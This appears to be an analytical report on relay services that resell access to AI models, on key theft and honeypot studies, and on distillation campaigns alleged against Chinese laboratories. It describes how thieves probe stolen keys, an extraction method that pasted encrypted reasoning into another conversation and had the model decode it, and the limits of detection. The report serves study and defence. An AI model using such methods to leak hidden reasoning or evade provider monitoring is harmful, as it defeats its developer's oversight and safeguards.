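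An advertised discount can be larger than what a customer actually saves. Qian warns that some relays may inflate the number of tokens they charge for. Switching between accounts also loses the provider's discount for repeated text. Suppose repeated text costs a tenth of the normal price and makes up 90 percent of what a programmer sends. On an official account, the programmer pays 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 of the full price for everything sent. A relay that takes 90 percent off the full price but always loses the discount for repeated text charges 0.10 of the full price, so the programmer saves about 47 percent compared with the official account.

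A very low price suggests that something other than ordinary resale pays for the service, but free credits, stolen cards, cheaper models sold under a false name and the sale of customers' conversations could all explain it. Several Chinese developers told Qian that cheap access merely attracts customers and that the profit comes from the stored prompts and answers. She could not verify that operators systematically sell them. She found several sets of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning, with no clear source, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Anyone with a Claude account could have collected those, so they are weak evidence that relays in particular were the source.

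Payments offer another way to study the market. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) reports on a survey of 100 services, of which 40 percent accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins (digital currencies tied to the value of ordinary money). Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing such payments, also found that payments from wallets it suspects are linked to China rise above normal in the days after an American company releases a model. It says the data cannot confirm the cause. The rise could come from laboratories rushing to copy the new model or from programmers who want to try it. The data also exclude payments made through WeChat or Alipay.

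### Identifiers that named the cloud host

A relay's replies sometimes reveal where they came from. A model's reply to a program includes a message identifier, whose format can differ between the model's developer and the cloud companies that host the model. Okta examined Ecomagent, a service that sold access to Claude and OpenAI models through its own endpoint. Ecomagent's website showed a sample reply whose identifier began with "msg_vrtx", which Okta took as a sign that the reply came through Vertex, Google's hosting platform for AI models.

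If Okta was right, Anthropic may have had few records of these customers, and Google was in the best position to act. The identifier also fitted Ecomagent's claim that it used credits for start-ups, because Google offers such credits. But when Okta tested the service, none of the replies contained the identifier. The operator may have changed suppliers since writing the example, or spread requests over several. A relay can also rewrite an identifier before passing a reply on, so the example supports only the claim that Ecomagent had used Vertex at some point.

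Like Poison Claude, Ecomagent had left open a page that showed its number of users, which was under 1,000. Okta passed its findings to Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Cloudflare. Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of Poison Claude's main site, but as of July 16, 2026 it had declined to act against the second address, which Poison Claude used to serve its customers.

### A consumer trade or a laboratory operation

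In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese organisations of using proxy accounts for "industrial-scale" distillation, and Anthropic had made similar accusations in February. Both described the proxies as part of a deliberate effort by a few laboratories. In her article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Qian argues that this misreads the market, because a much larger trade operates openly on GitHub, Telegram and the shopping site Taobao and sells mostly to ordinary users.

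A good deal of evidence supports her. The relays advertise in public, publish prices and run customer support, which would be strange for a secret operation serving a handful of laboratories. China's security ministry also seems to assume a broad market. Jiang (2026), in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*, reports that the ministry warned developers in June about privacy breaches and illicit data trading on these platforms. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, also describes a range of users, but its list follows Qian's so closely that it is probably not independent confirmation.

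However, a broad customer base does not show who uses most of the access. If 10,000 hobbyists each bought a million tokens a month and two laboratories each bought 50 billion, the laboratories would be 0.02 percent of the customers but receive about 91 percent of the tokens. Lenhard names distillation as one of three main uses, alongside low prices and regional bans. Lenhard also quotes a forum member who called distillation an industry worth billions of yuan, but the claim is anonymous and comes from a forum where relay operators discuss their business.

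Team Cymru's figures are also inconclusive. Customers of the 304 relays uploaded an average of up to 3.5 gigabytes per address. At about four bytes per token, that equals roughly 730 requests a day of 150,000 tokens each. A programmer running several agents all day could send that much, and so could an office whose staff share one address. The average also doesn't show whether a few addresses sent most of the data. A breakdown by address would help test Qian's argument.

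The two explanations could also both be true. A laboratory that bought a relay's stored conversations would get Claude's answers to real programming problems without sending a prompt, and the relay's customers would all be ordinary programmers. Qian raises this possibility. If it is right, a provider looking for accounts that behave like a laboratory could miss the distillation entirely.

### Many customers under one credential

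Every gateway has to choose which of its own accounts to use for each customer. Providers save repeated text separately for each account or subdivision of an account, so two customers under one credential can end up sharing saved text, which creates a privacy risk for both. Because of this risk, Sun and colleagues ran five open-source gateways connected to OpenAI and Anthropic to study how they make this choice. None tied each customer to a separate credential at the provider by default.

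A provider cannot treat several customers under one key as a sign of resale, because a company that installs one of these programs with its default settings will produce the same pattern. Sun and colleagues tested five of the 29 programs they found, so others may behave differently. Their result also applies only to the default settings, which an administrator can change.

The providers' limits make it hard for a gateway to keep its customers' saved text separate. OpenAI separates saved text only between organisations, and a customer cannot buy a second organisation online. Anthropic separates it between workspaces, which are subdivisions of an organisation's account, but allows at most 100 per organisation. Amazon's and Google's clouds separate Claude's saved text only between organisations. A gateway with more customers than available organisations or workspaces must put at least two customers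 in the same one. With 881 customers and 100 workspaces, each workspace would hold almost nine customers on average.

That limit applies most strictly to an honest gateway with one official account. An operator with hundreds of accounts registered under other names has more divisions available and could, in principle, give each customer a separate one. But it would have little reason to, because much of its profit comes from selling the unused part of each account to other customers.

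Sun and colleagues recommend that gateways attach a label derived from each customer's identity and keep it attached all the way to the provider. They estimate that this would raise costs by 1.7 to 2.5 percent if the gateway places the label after the public instructions that all customers share. The labels are meant to protect privacy, but they might also help with detection. A provider could see that a company's key served 60 people without learning their names. A relay could invent or withhold labels, so the labels would mainly help legitimate gateways explain their traffic.

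### What the customer receives

Some relays do not deliver the model they advertise. The Chinese security ministry mentioned bait-and-switch models in its warning, according to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*. Qian reports that Chinese users have a word for a model that seems to have become less intelligent. Customers usually notice a substitution only on difficult tasks and cannot easily prove it.

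Researchers can test for substitution in two ways. The first is to ask the relay and the official service the same questions. Zhang and colleagues, at Germany's CISPA research centre, did this in the study of shadow APIs that Qian cites. A service sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37.00 percent on a set of medical questions, while Google's own endpoint scored 83.82 percent. A difference that large means customers did not get the performance they had paid for, but it does not by itself prove that the relay used another model, because cutting off long prompts or changing the model's settings could also lower the score.

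The second method is a fingerprint test. Researchers send a fixed set of questions to many known models and record how each one tends to answer, including its wording and how it refuses. They send the same questions to the relay and see which model its answers most resemble. This works even when the substitute model scores well on exams. Zhang and colleagues' tests failed to confirm the advertised model 45.83 percent of the time. Eleven failures in 24 tests would give that percentage, so the number of tests may have been small. If it was 24, the uncertainty range would be roughly 28 to 65 percent.

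A relay that substitutes only some requests is harder to catch. If it does so for a fraction *s* of them at random, and the test recognises every substitute, the chance that *k* questions miss all of them is

(1 − *s*)<sup>*k*</sup>

A test of twenty questions has about a 1 percent chance of missing a relay that replaces one request in five, and about a 36 percent chance of missing one that replaces one request in twenty.

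Zhang and colleagues found 17 unofficial services by looking at what researchers had used in 187 academic papers. The result is worrying for science, since some of those papers may report on the wrong model. But the sample is also limited, because services popular with academics may not resemble the relays that sell Claude to programmers, who use the model all day and might notice a poor substitute sooner.

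Still, because of substitution, some traffic sold as access to a frontier model never reaches the model's developer. A count of relays, or of their customers, therefore overstates relayed access to that developer's models, though nobody can yet say by how much. The 45.83 percent figure is a share of tests rather than of customers' requests, and a relay that fails a test may still send most of its traffic to the real model. Substitution also affects estimates of distillation, because a laboratory that buys a relay's stored conversations may be training on a cheaper model's answers labeled as Claude's.

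A provider could measure this better than outsiders can. It could buy access to a relay, send prompts that each contain a unique phrase, and search its own records for those phrases. Each match would identify one of the relay's accounts. If a phrase never appears, the relay either used another model or sent the request through a cloud company, whose records the provider cannot search.

Repeated purchases could also give a rough estimate of the pool's size. Suppose one round of prompts reaches 20 accounts, a second round reaches 20, and 8 accounts appear in both. The estimated pool size is then 20 × 20 / 8 = 50 accounts. This method assumes that the relay picks accounts at random and the pool stays the same between rounds. Relays replace accounts as providers close them, so the second round would have to follow quickly.

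## Stolen keys in honeypots and court records

Some relays use stolen keys. Theft is easier to detect than lending because the key's owner wants it to stop. The owner receives the bill, knows which requests were genuine and can revoke the key. Someone who lends an account, however, can tell the provider that all its traffic is their own.

The cloud security company Sysdig named the practice LLMjacking in 2024, from "large language model" and "hijacking". Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* defines it as illegally obtaining access to a model, usually with stolen credentials, so that the victim pays for the usage. Most of what is known about LLMjacking comes from companies that sell protection against it.

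### From a leaked key to a relay

Developers sometimes leave keys in code they publish on GitHub. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding such mistakes, counted about 23.8 million passwords, keys and other secrets in public GitHub changes made during 2024. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) points out that the count depends on what the software treats as a secret and does not show how many still worked.

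Malware also collects credentials. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes data that appeared on Telegram in August and came from 5,871 infected computers. Okta's researchers found thousands of unexpired session tokens for technology and AI companies in the data, along with dozens of valid API keys. Device-bound sessions would make such tokens much less useful on another machine.

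*LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) was Sysdig's first account of what intruders do with stolen credentials. The intruders took cloud credentials from a server running outdated web software. Their script could test credentials for ten AI services without running real prompts. It sent Amazon a deliberately invalid request, because the type of error showed whether the credentials could reach a model. It also checked whether the account recorded prompts. These tests cost the owner almost nothing, so a spending alert would miss them, but they leave entries in the account's activity log.

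The intruders then tried to use models through software that identified itself as OAI Reverse Proxy, an open-source relay program. Brucato inferred from this that the intruders wanted to resell access, but did not trace a sale.

Brucato also calculated how much a thief could spend. Amazon's limit for Claude 2 was 500,000 tokens a minute in each region, and the average price was $0.016 per thousand tokens. Using the full limit in four regions all day would cost

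500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080

That figure is a hypothetical maximum at 2024 prices. CyberInsider's *LLMjacking attacks escalate, driving costs to over $100,000/day* reports that Sysdig later raised its estimate and saw requests increase tenfold by July 2024.

Revoking the original key may not be enough. HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time* describes an intruder who became an administrator in under ten minutes, created new keys and used 19 identities within the victim's account. The owner would have had to find and close all of them.

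### Keys planted on purpose

A honeypot is a decoy system or planted credential set up only to record who uses it. Permiso, a security company, planted a key because it could not see what thieves were doing with its clients' accounts. Amazon's standard logs omit prompts and answers, and Krebs on Security (2024) reports that none of the victims had turned on full logging.

In *When AI Gets Hijacked*, Permiso describes publishing a working Amazon key on GitHub on June 25, 2024, with prompt recording turned on. Strangers tried the key within minutes. Over the next six weeks, attempts came from twelve networks, and on August 5 one user's requests increased sharply. Permiso recorded more than 75,000 successful requests in two days, almost all from one address in Moldova. Most were for sexual role-play, and a small share involved child sexual exploitation. Permiso concluded that a chatbot service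 was using the key to serve its own customers, but could not identify the service.

Amazon blocked the misuse about 35 hours after the surge began and 42 days after the first malicious use. Amazon had emailed Permiso about the exposed key on the first day, so an ordinary customer could have stopped the misuse much sooner, but Permiso left the key working to see what would happen. Amazon's automatic quarantine, applied on August 1, did not yet restrict Bedrock.

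By default, the relay program that Brucato identified does not use Amazon keys from accounts that record prompts. Permiso's decoy would therefore have missed operators who kept that setting, and its 75,000 requests may not represent the wider trade. The default also gives key owners another reason to turn recording on, because it may deter some thieves and reveal what others ask.

Several other teams measured how quickly someone tries a leaked key. Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* reports that Entro, another security company, planted working Amazon keys on GitHub, Reddit and the text-sharing site Pastebin. The first attempt came after 17 minutes on average and 9 minutes at the fastest. Cabra does not say how many keys Entro planted, so the average may rest on very few. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, saw attackers in a cryptocurrency-mining campaign use a key within five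 minutes of its appearance on GitHub. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* cites a study by Cybenari in which the first use came after 127 seconds on GitHub and 60 seconds on npm, a library of JavaScript code.

These times may partly measure how quickly defenders respond. Noah Pack, a researcher writing for the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks internet attacks, planted Amazon keys on GitHub and found that almost all the attempts to use them came from one company. He said in an interview for The CyberWire's *Research Saturday 4.6.24* (2024) that the first attempt came from Amazon itself. GitHub forwards anything that looks like an Amazon key to Amazon, which tests it so that it can warn the owner. A study that counts any use of a key as an attack would count Amazon's test as a very fast attack.

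*Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (2023) is the nearest academic work, though it used server login details rather than AI keys. The researchers put 120 decoy storage folders on Amazon's cloud for a month in 2022, some containing login details for a decoy server. They recorded eight cases in which people used content from the folders to try to log in. Matching the attempted passwords to the planted ones gave stronger evidence of misuse than a visit to a folder would have. A similar study with AI keys could separate Amazon's and GitHub's checks from other attempts and report how many keys it planted.

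### Decoy servers that need no key

Some companies run downloadable models on their own servers, using programs such as Ollama. If a company leaves its server open to the internet without requiring a login, strangers can use the model without stealing a credential.

*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reports on decoys run by Pillar Security, which sells AI security software. The decoys recorded 35,000 "attack sessions" between December 2025 and January 2026, about 972 a day. Cohen and Fogel describe a chain in which scanners find open servers, other machines test them two to eight hours later, and a marketplace resells access at 40 to 60 percent below the official price.

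The delay is consistent with the operator running a scanner, but Cohen and Fogel acknowledge that the operator might instead be reading public scan results. By late January, 60 percent of the attack traffic came from a separate campaign, so the 35,000 sessions don't measure how often this marketplace tried to obtain access.

An academic study, *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), found much more scanning than use. Its four imitation Ollama servers received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses over 84 days, from June 29 to September 20, 2026. About 79 percent of the requests asked only for information about the server or its models. About 56,000 tried to use a model, and most of the prompts were simple tests, such as multiplying two numbers.

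The servers had no model behind them and could answer only simple or expected questions. An operator looking for access to resell might have left after a wrong answer, so the study probably underestimates what would happen to a working server. Elzer and colleagues caution that legitimate research scanners cause some of this traffic. Such scanners may also account for some of Pillar's sessions.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

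In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia over the use of stolen keys on Azure, its cloud service. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) gives the company's account of how the scheme worked. These are allegations, not court findings.

Microsoft alleges that the group stole API keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Users typed image requests into a program called de3u, which sent them to a relay. The relay forwarded the requests to Azure with stolen keys, saved the images on a rented Amazon server and returned them to the users. Microsoft says the group made thousands of harmful images this way. The relay ran versions of OAI Reverse Proxy, which also appears in Sysdig's and Permiso's accounts. Anyone can download that program, so its use in all three cases does not show that they are connected.

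Microsoft discovered in late July 2024 that someone was using customers' keys to generate prohibited content, and then found that the keys were stolen. The complaint describes software that classifies prompts and images, looks for repeated violations and sends flagged cases to staff, but does not specify which part of this system first flagged the activity. Azure normally keeps prompts and generated content for up to 30 days, although approved customers can turn this off.

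The content attracted attention, so a relay whose customers asked for ordinary images might have lasted longer. The complaint mentions three users who allegedly gained access but did not appear to break the content rules. Microsoft added them after its original complaint. A filter for prohibited images would not be expected to flag their requests.

In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the group Storm-2139 and divides it into the tools' creators, suppliers and users. Microsoft also identified two people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

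Microsoft says the group collected exposed keys from public sources, but the complaint, filed the same day, says Microsoft does not know exactly how the defendants obtained all the keys.

The lawsuit produced tips that traffic records alone would not have. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on, and suspected members then began blaming one another in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. The sender of one email claimed that a relay had more than 3,500 users. Microsoft published the email but did not say whether it had confirmed the number.

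### Bills reported in 2026

Victims and security companies have reported the following charges. Some victims may have obtained refunds later.

| Victim | Reported charge | Source |
|---|---|---|
| An unnamed organisation | Nearly $1 million | Kirk |
| A company in Japan | About $128,000 | TechRadar's *$15k bill destroyed a solo developer's startup* |
| A three-person start-up in Mexico | $82,314 in about two days | Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky-high AI costs for startup* |
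| A software architect | $25,000 | Kirk |
| The owner of a Google Maps key from 2018 | $19,000 | *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation* (2026) |
| A solo developer | $15,400 | TechRadar |
| A family tyre shop in Brazil | $14,000 | *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026) |

Large bills are more likely to make the news, so the table does not show what a typical theft costs. The two forum posts also do not describe ordinary carelessness, because their writers say that old Google Maps keys had gained access to Gemini, Google's AI model, without a warning. Website owners often put Maps keys where any visitor can see them, so a key that had been fairly safe to display could suddenly run up a large AI bill.

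### What the owner of a key can monitor

A spending alert is simple to set up, but how soon it arrives depends on how quickly the provider updates its billing data. The solo developer revoked the key within minutes of an alert and still owed $15,400. The Brazilian shop's charges took ten hours to appear. At the Mexican start-up, which normally spent about $180 a month, the thief spent an average of about $1,715 an hour. With the same ten-hour delay, even an alert set at one dollar would have arrived after roughly $17,000 of charges.

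A hard cap is safer if it counts requests or tokens as they arrive, though it can stop a company's own product when legitimate demand rises. Kirk also recommends accepting a key only from approved network addresses, a rule the provider has to enforce. TechRadar reports that the Japanese company had address restrictions at its firewall, but a company's firewall usually cannot stop a stranger from sending the key directly to Google.

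Theft can show up in the activity log before it shows up on the bill. The first four signals below are based on the thefts and planted-key studies, and the fifth follows from how thieves look for models to use.

| Signal | Why a thief might cause it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A query about spending or available models from a key that normally only sends prompts | The thief is working out what the key is worth | An administrator is checking the account |
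| Someone reads or changes the prompt-recording setting | The thief wants to know whether anyone can see the prompts | A privacy review |
| Requests in a region the company has never used | The thief wants an additional usage limit | A new office or backup system |
| A program's key appears with a web browser's name | A person is exploring the account by hand | A developer is testing something |
| Requests to a model the company has never used | The thief's customers want that model | A new product or a software update |

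Permiso says legitimate requests made with long-lived Amazon keys rarely carry a browser name, but it gives no false positive rate. A small company with one program and one model can treat any of these changes as suspicious, but a large company whose staff try new models every week would need to know which key belongs to which program.

Owners can also plant decoy keys. *Breach detection at scale with AWS honey tokens* (Bourke and Grzelak, 2018) describes a system that puts decoy Amazon keys on staff computers and alerts the security team when someone uses one. The decoy needs almost no permissions, because any attempt to use it triggers the alert. Tracebit's *Deploying effective canary AWS credentials* warns against hiding decoys where no intruder will look, or in places so public that scanners constantly trigger them.

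Suppose a server holds seven real keys and three decoys that look the same. An intruder who tries one key at random has a 30 percent chance of triggering the alarm, which rises to 71 percent with three keys. A script that tests all ten will trigger it. The alarm works before the thief has spent any money, provided somebody responds to it. But it does not detect an employee who lends out a real key, because the employee knows which key works and has no reason to try the others.

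## What AI companies and agencies report about account networks

Outside researchers can count relays and plant decoy keys, but only an AI company can see which of its accounts took part in a campaign and the prompts those accounts sent. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published some of this information, mostly while accusing Chinese laboratories of distilling their models without permission. Neither company released the records behind its figures.

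### Three campaigns against Claude

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for about four fifths of the exchanges.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it allegedly wanted | Evidence Anthropic named |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Written-out reasoning, grading of answers, and replies on political subjects that would pass Chinese censorship | Synchronised traffic, identical patterns, shared payment methods, and request metadata that led to particular researchers |
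| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, and tool use | Request metadata, details of its servers and networks, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

Shared payment methods and synchronised timing can link accounts into a cluster, but they don't show who runs it. Anthropic identified the laboratories largely from request metadata, the information that accompanies a prompt, but didn't say which details it used. A match with a senior Moonshot employee's profile is good evidence that someone at Moonshot used the account, but weaker evidence of distillation, because engineers at an AI laboratory also use coding tools for ordinary work.

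The purpose is easier to infer from the prompts. Anthropic gives an approximate example that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. One such prompt is unremarkable, but Anthropic describes receiving variations of it tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A software company may also send the same instructions with every customer's question, but it would normally send them all from one business account.

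Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This suggests that someone was coordinating the accounts. However, many ordinary customers also switch on release day, and a relay might too, because its customers ask for the newest model. Anthropic did not publish a comparison with how quickly other heavy users switched.

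Anthropic reports that laboratories bought much of this access from commercial proxy services, and that one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic does not say whether those accounts are among the 24,000. If they are, a single operator supplied most of the accounts in the case, and some of them also carried requests from unrelated customers. That would fit Qian's argument in ChinaTalk that a broad consumer trade supplies the access.

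The number of exchanges does not show how much the laboratories gained. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, in the AI newsletter Interconnects, suggests a rough assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which would mean that Moonshot and MiniMax collected between 164 billion and 410 billion tokens. The law and national security website Just Security cautions that outsiders cannot easily measure how much a campaign improves a model. Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that policymakers should answer that question before they restrict access further.

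### Twenty-six exchanges a day

In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter about Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, reports that Anthropic called it the "largest known distillation attack" on its models and dated it from April 22 to June 5. Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 accounts. Over those 45 days, the average was

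28,800,000 / (25,000 × 45) ≈ 26 exchanges per account per day

If every account had behaved like the average one, an Anthropic limit of 100 exchanges per account per day would not have restricted any of them. Halving the campaign would have required a limit of 13 a day, which would have interrupted many paying programmers, because a coding tool can make 26 requests while fixing one bug. The operator could then have made up the loss by opening another 25,000 accounts. Toner (2026), in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, describes a general trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use, and says the companies' monitoring has had "mixed success".

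Use was probably very uneven across the accounts. If a fifth of them had sent 80 percent of the exchanges, those 5,000 accounts would have averaged 102 exchanges a day and the other 20,000 about 6.

The calculation also assumes that every account stayed open for all 45 days. If Anthropic had closed each one after five days, about 2,800 would have been open at a time, each averaging about 230 exchanges a day. A limit of 100 a day per account would then have cut the total by more than half, at least until the operator opened more accounts. To judge how useful a limit would have been, we would need to know how long the accounts lasted and how busy each one was.

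Moonshot's accounts in the February case must have been far busier than most. Anthropic says there were "hundreds" of them, so their 3.4 million exchanges average at least 3,400 per account, compared with about 670 across all three campaigns.

Two later cases involved lighter use. Anthropic says in a September report, cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25.

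| Alleged campaign | Length | Accounts | Exchanges or prompts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, against Claude | 45 days | Nearly 25,000 | 28.8 million | 26 |
| Moonshot, passing customers' requests to Claude | 10 days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 6 |
| Partly Moonshot, against OpenAI's models | 2 days | Over 4,000 | 16,000 | 2 |

The last row counts only prompts that fitted a particular pattern, so those accounts may have sent many others.

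If Anthropic is right about the 300,000 requests, Moonshot was running a relay itself, and people who thought they were using its Kimi models were getting answers from Claude. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* adds that Anthropic linked one of the rerouted queries, about closed-circuit television surveillance, to China's People's Liberation Army. A detector looking for repetitive training prompts could easily have missed these requests because they were real questions from customers.

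### Copied reasoning at OpenAI

OpenAI made its complaints about DeepSeek public in a memo to US lawmakers in February. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek in the memo of using "obfuscated methods" to get past its defences, and linked some accounts to DeepSeek employees. Google complained of similar campaigns that month. Johnson writes that security experts at Google and elsewhere say Chinese companies buy thousands of individual accounts on black or grey markets.

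*Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which OpenAI published on September 30, describes operators who wanted the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI normally hides this text because it could help a competitor train a model to solve problems the same way. Tom's Hardware explains that OpenAI gives the customer's program an encrypted copy, which the program returns with its next request, so OpenAI doesn't have to store it. The operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to write it out in plain text. OpenAI has since blocked this method.

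At two prompts per user per day, the content of the prompts could have attracted attention even though their volume would not have. Few customers other than security researchers have an innocent reason to ask a model to decode reasoning from a different conversation, so even one such request is worth examining. According to Tom's Hardware, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, a paper dated August 10, tested a related method on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July. OpenAI dates the campaign's first, low-volume activity to July 1, so a little of that activity may have come from this research.

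Reports of the case differ on whether the operation grew. Johnson writes that the number of suspicious users had climbed to 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation. That would mean it grew almost fourfold in a few days. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* says instead that further investigation found related prompts across more than 15,000 users. The larger group may therefore have been active all along, in which case OpenAI's first search detected only about a quarter of it.

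OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people associated with Moonshot and says it is unclear whether a single actor was behind all of it. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the attribution and told his publication it was withholding further information for security reasons. Tom's Hardware adds that OpenAI did not say how many of the users had links to Moonshot or how often the extraction worked. OpenAI's caution is reasonable because publishing the clues could help operators hide them, but without them outsiders cannot check the claim.

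### What three US agencies advise

On September 8, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They say the companies use relays, cloud platforms and aggregators, and switch routes automatically when a provider blocks one. They say the companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them across teams of developers.

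The agencies recommend three signals of heavy use, and the ratio of usage to price is probably the most useful for detecting shared subscriptions. Suppose a $200 monthly subscription normally covers use that would cost $600 if the provider billed each request separately. An account whose use would have cost $4,000 stands out. A team taking turns on one login could easily reach that figure, but so could one programmer who runs agents all night.

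Another signal is a new account that uses its full allowance immediately. Most new customers start slowly, but a pool operator has reason to use as much of an account's allowance as possible before the provider closes it. A programmer who opens a second subscription after exhausting the first would look the same, as would the entrepreneur with several subscriptions whom Cheng interviewed. The agencies also suggest looking for accounts that send requests at the rate of a large enterprise.

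These signals are suited to detecting a small number of busy accounts. An account that sends 26 short prompts a day would trigger none of them, although 26 requests that each include a large body of code might. The signals can therefore complement the search for groups of lightly used accounts but can't replace it.

The agencies also advise providers to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillation, so that the answers are less useful for training. This could work without an immediate ban, after which the operator would know to open new accounts. However, a customer wrongly suspected of distillation may not notice that the answers are weaker and may put faulty code into a product, whereas an error message would at least let them complain. If the suspected account belongs to a relay, the altered answers will also reach the relay's ordinary customers. The agencies warn that the Chinese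 companies test answer quality to detect such measures.

The advisory adds details relevant to Anthropic's February accusations. The agencies say MiniMax used Claude Code to write and review its own internal software, as well as for distillation, so some traffic from its accounts may have been ordinary, if unauthorised, programming. They also say MiniMax tried to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product, which is a much more distinctive clue than programming prompts.

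Parts of the advisory are hard to reconcile with model release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 first appeared. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, but anyone can download that model's weights, so distilling it would not require an OpenAI account. Both problems are reasons not to treat the lists as a precise record of what happened on the companies' endpoints, though neither disproves the main accusation.

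### Replies and independent evidence

Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation, Tom's Hardware reports. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thought that month that it was too soon to know whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Moonshot's denial came before OpenAI's September report and covered only how the company made Kimi K3, not whether people linked to Moonshot ran the accounts or whether Moonshot sent its customers' questions to Claude.

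China's commerce ministry responded to the American agencies on September 9, the day after the advisory, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

Nobody outside the companies and agencies has checked how many of the named accounts belonged to a campaign. If Anthropic had included 5 percent of its 24,000 named accounts by mistake, 1,200 of them would be unrelated, and the published totals would look much the same. Anthropic and OpenAI also have interests in the outcome. They compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic used its February post to argue for export controls on AI chips. But closing thousands of paid accounts costs a provider money, which suggests that the companies believe their own findings.

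The paper on stolen reasoning provides some independent support. Its researchers showed that people could extract hidden reasoning from all three American companies' models, and OpenAI confirmed that the methods were real. After the companies acknowledged the report, the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks, which confirms that the fixes worked against the original methods. The findings confirm that the weakness existed, but they can't show who used it or how often.

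### Sharing indicators between companies

When an operator spreads accounts across several providers, the companies can combine some of the evidence by exchanging indicators. These are details from one investigation that another company can look for in its own records, such as a network address, a payment card, an email domain or the wording of a repeated prompt.

Suppose Anthropic has two suspicious accounts, one paying with card P and the other with card Q, and it has found no link between them. At OpenAI, a single account has used both cards, perhaps because a bank declined the first. If OpenAI shares that link, Anthropic can connect its own two accounts. Neither company has to see the other's prompts, and they could compare scrambled versions of the card numbers.

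Sharing indicators between providers can also help detect groups of accounts that are too small to stand out. If an operator spreads 300 accounts evenly over three providers, each provider has only 100 to find. Indicators from another provider could identify the first few. Khilar's prompt comparison needed a few known accounts like these to find the rest.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies exchange information on distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. OpenAI confirmed it takes part. Google, Anthropic and the forum declined to comment, although Anthropic had said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI gave its July findings to the forum and to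 government channels, and worked with outside providers to act on accounts whose traffic passed through their services.

The cloud companies may have the most to contribute, since Anthropic sees little of the traffic that reaches Claude through them. The NSA, CISA and FBI also want aggregators to take part, because some remove identifying user information before forwarding requests. It is unclear what an aggregator would gain from helping a provider find and remove the aggregator's own customers.

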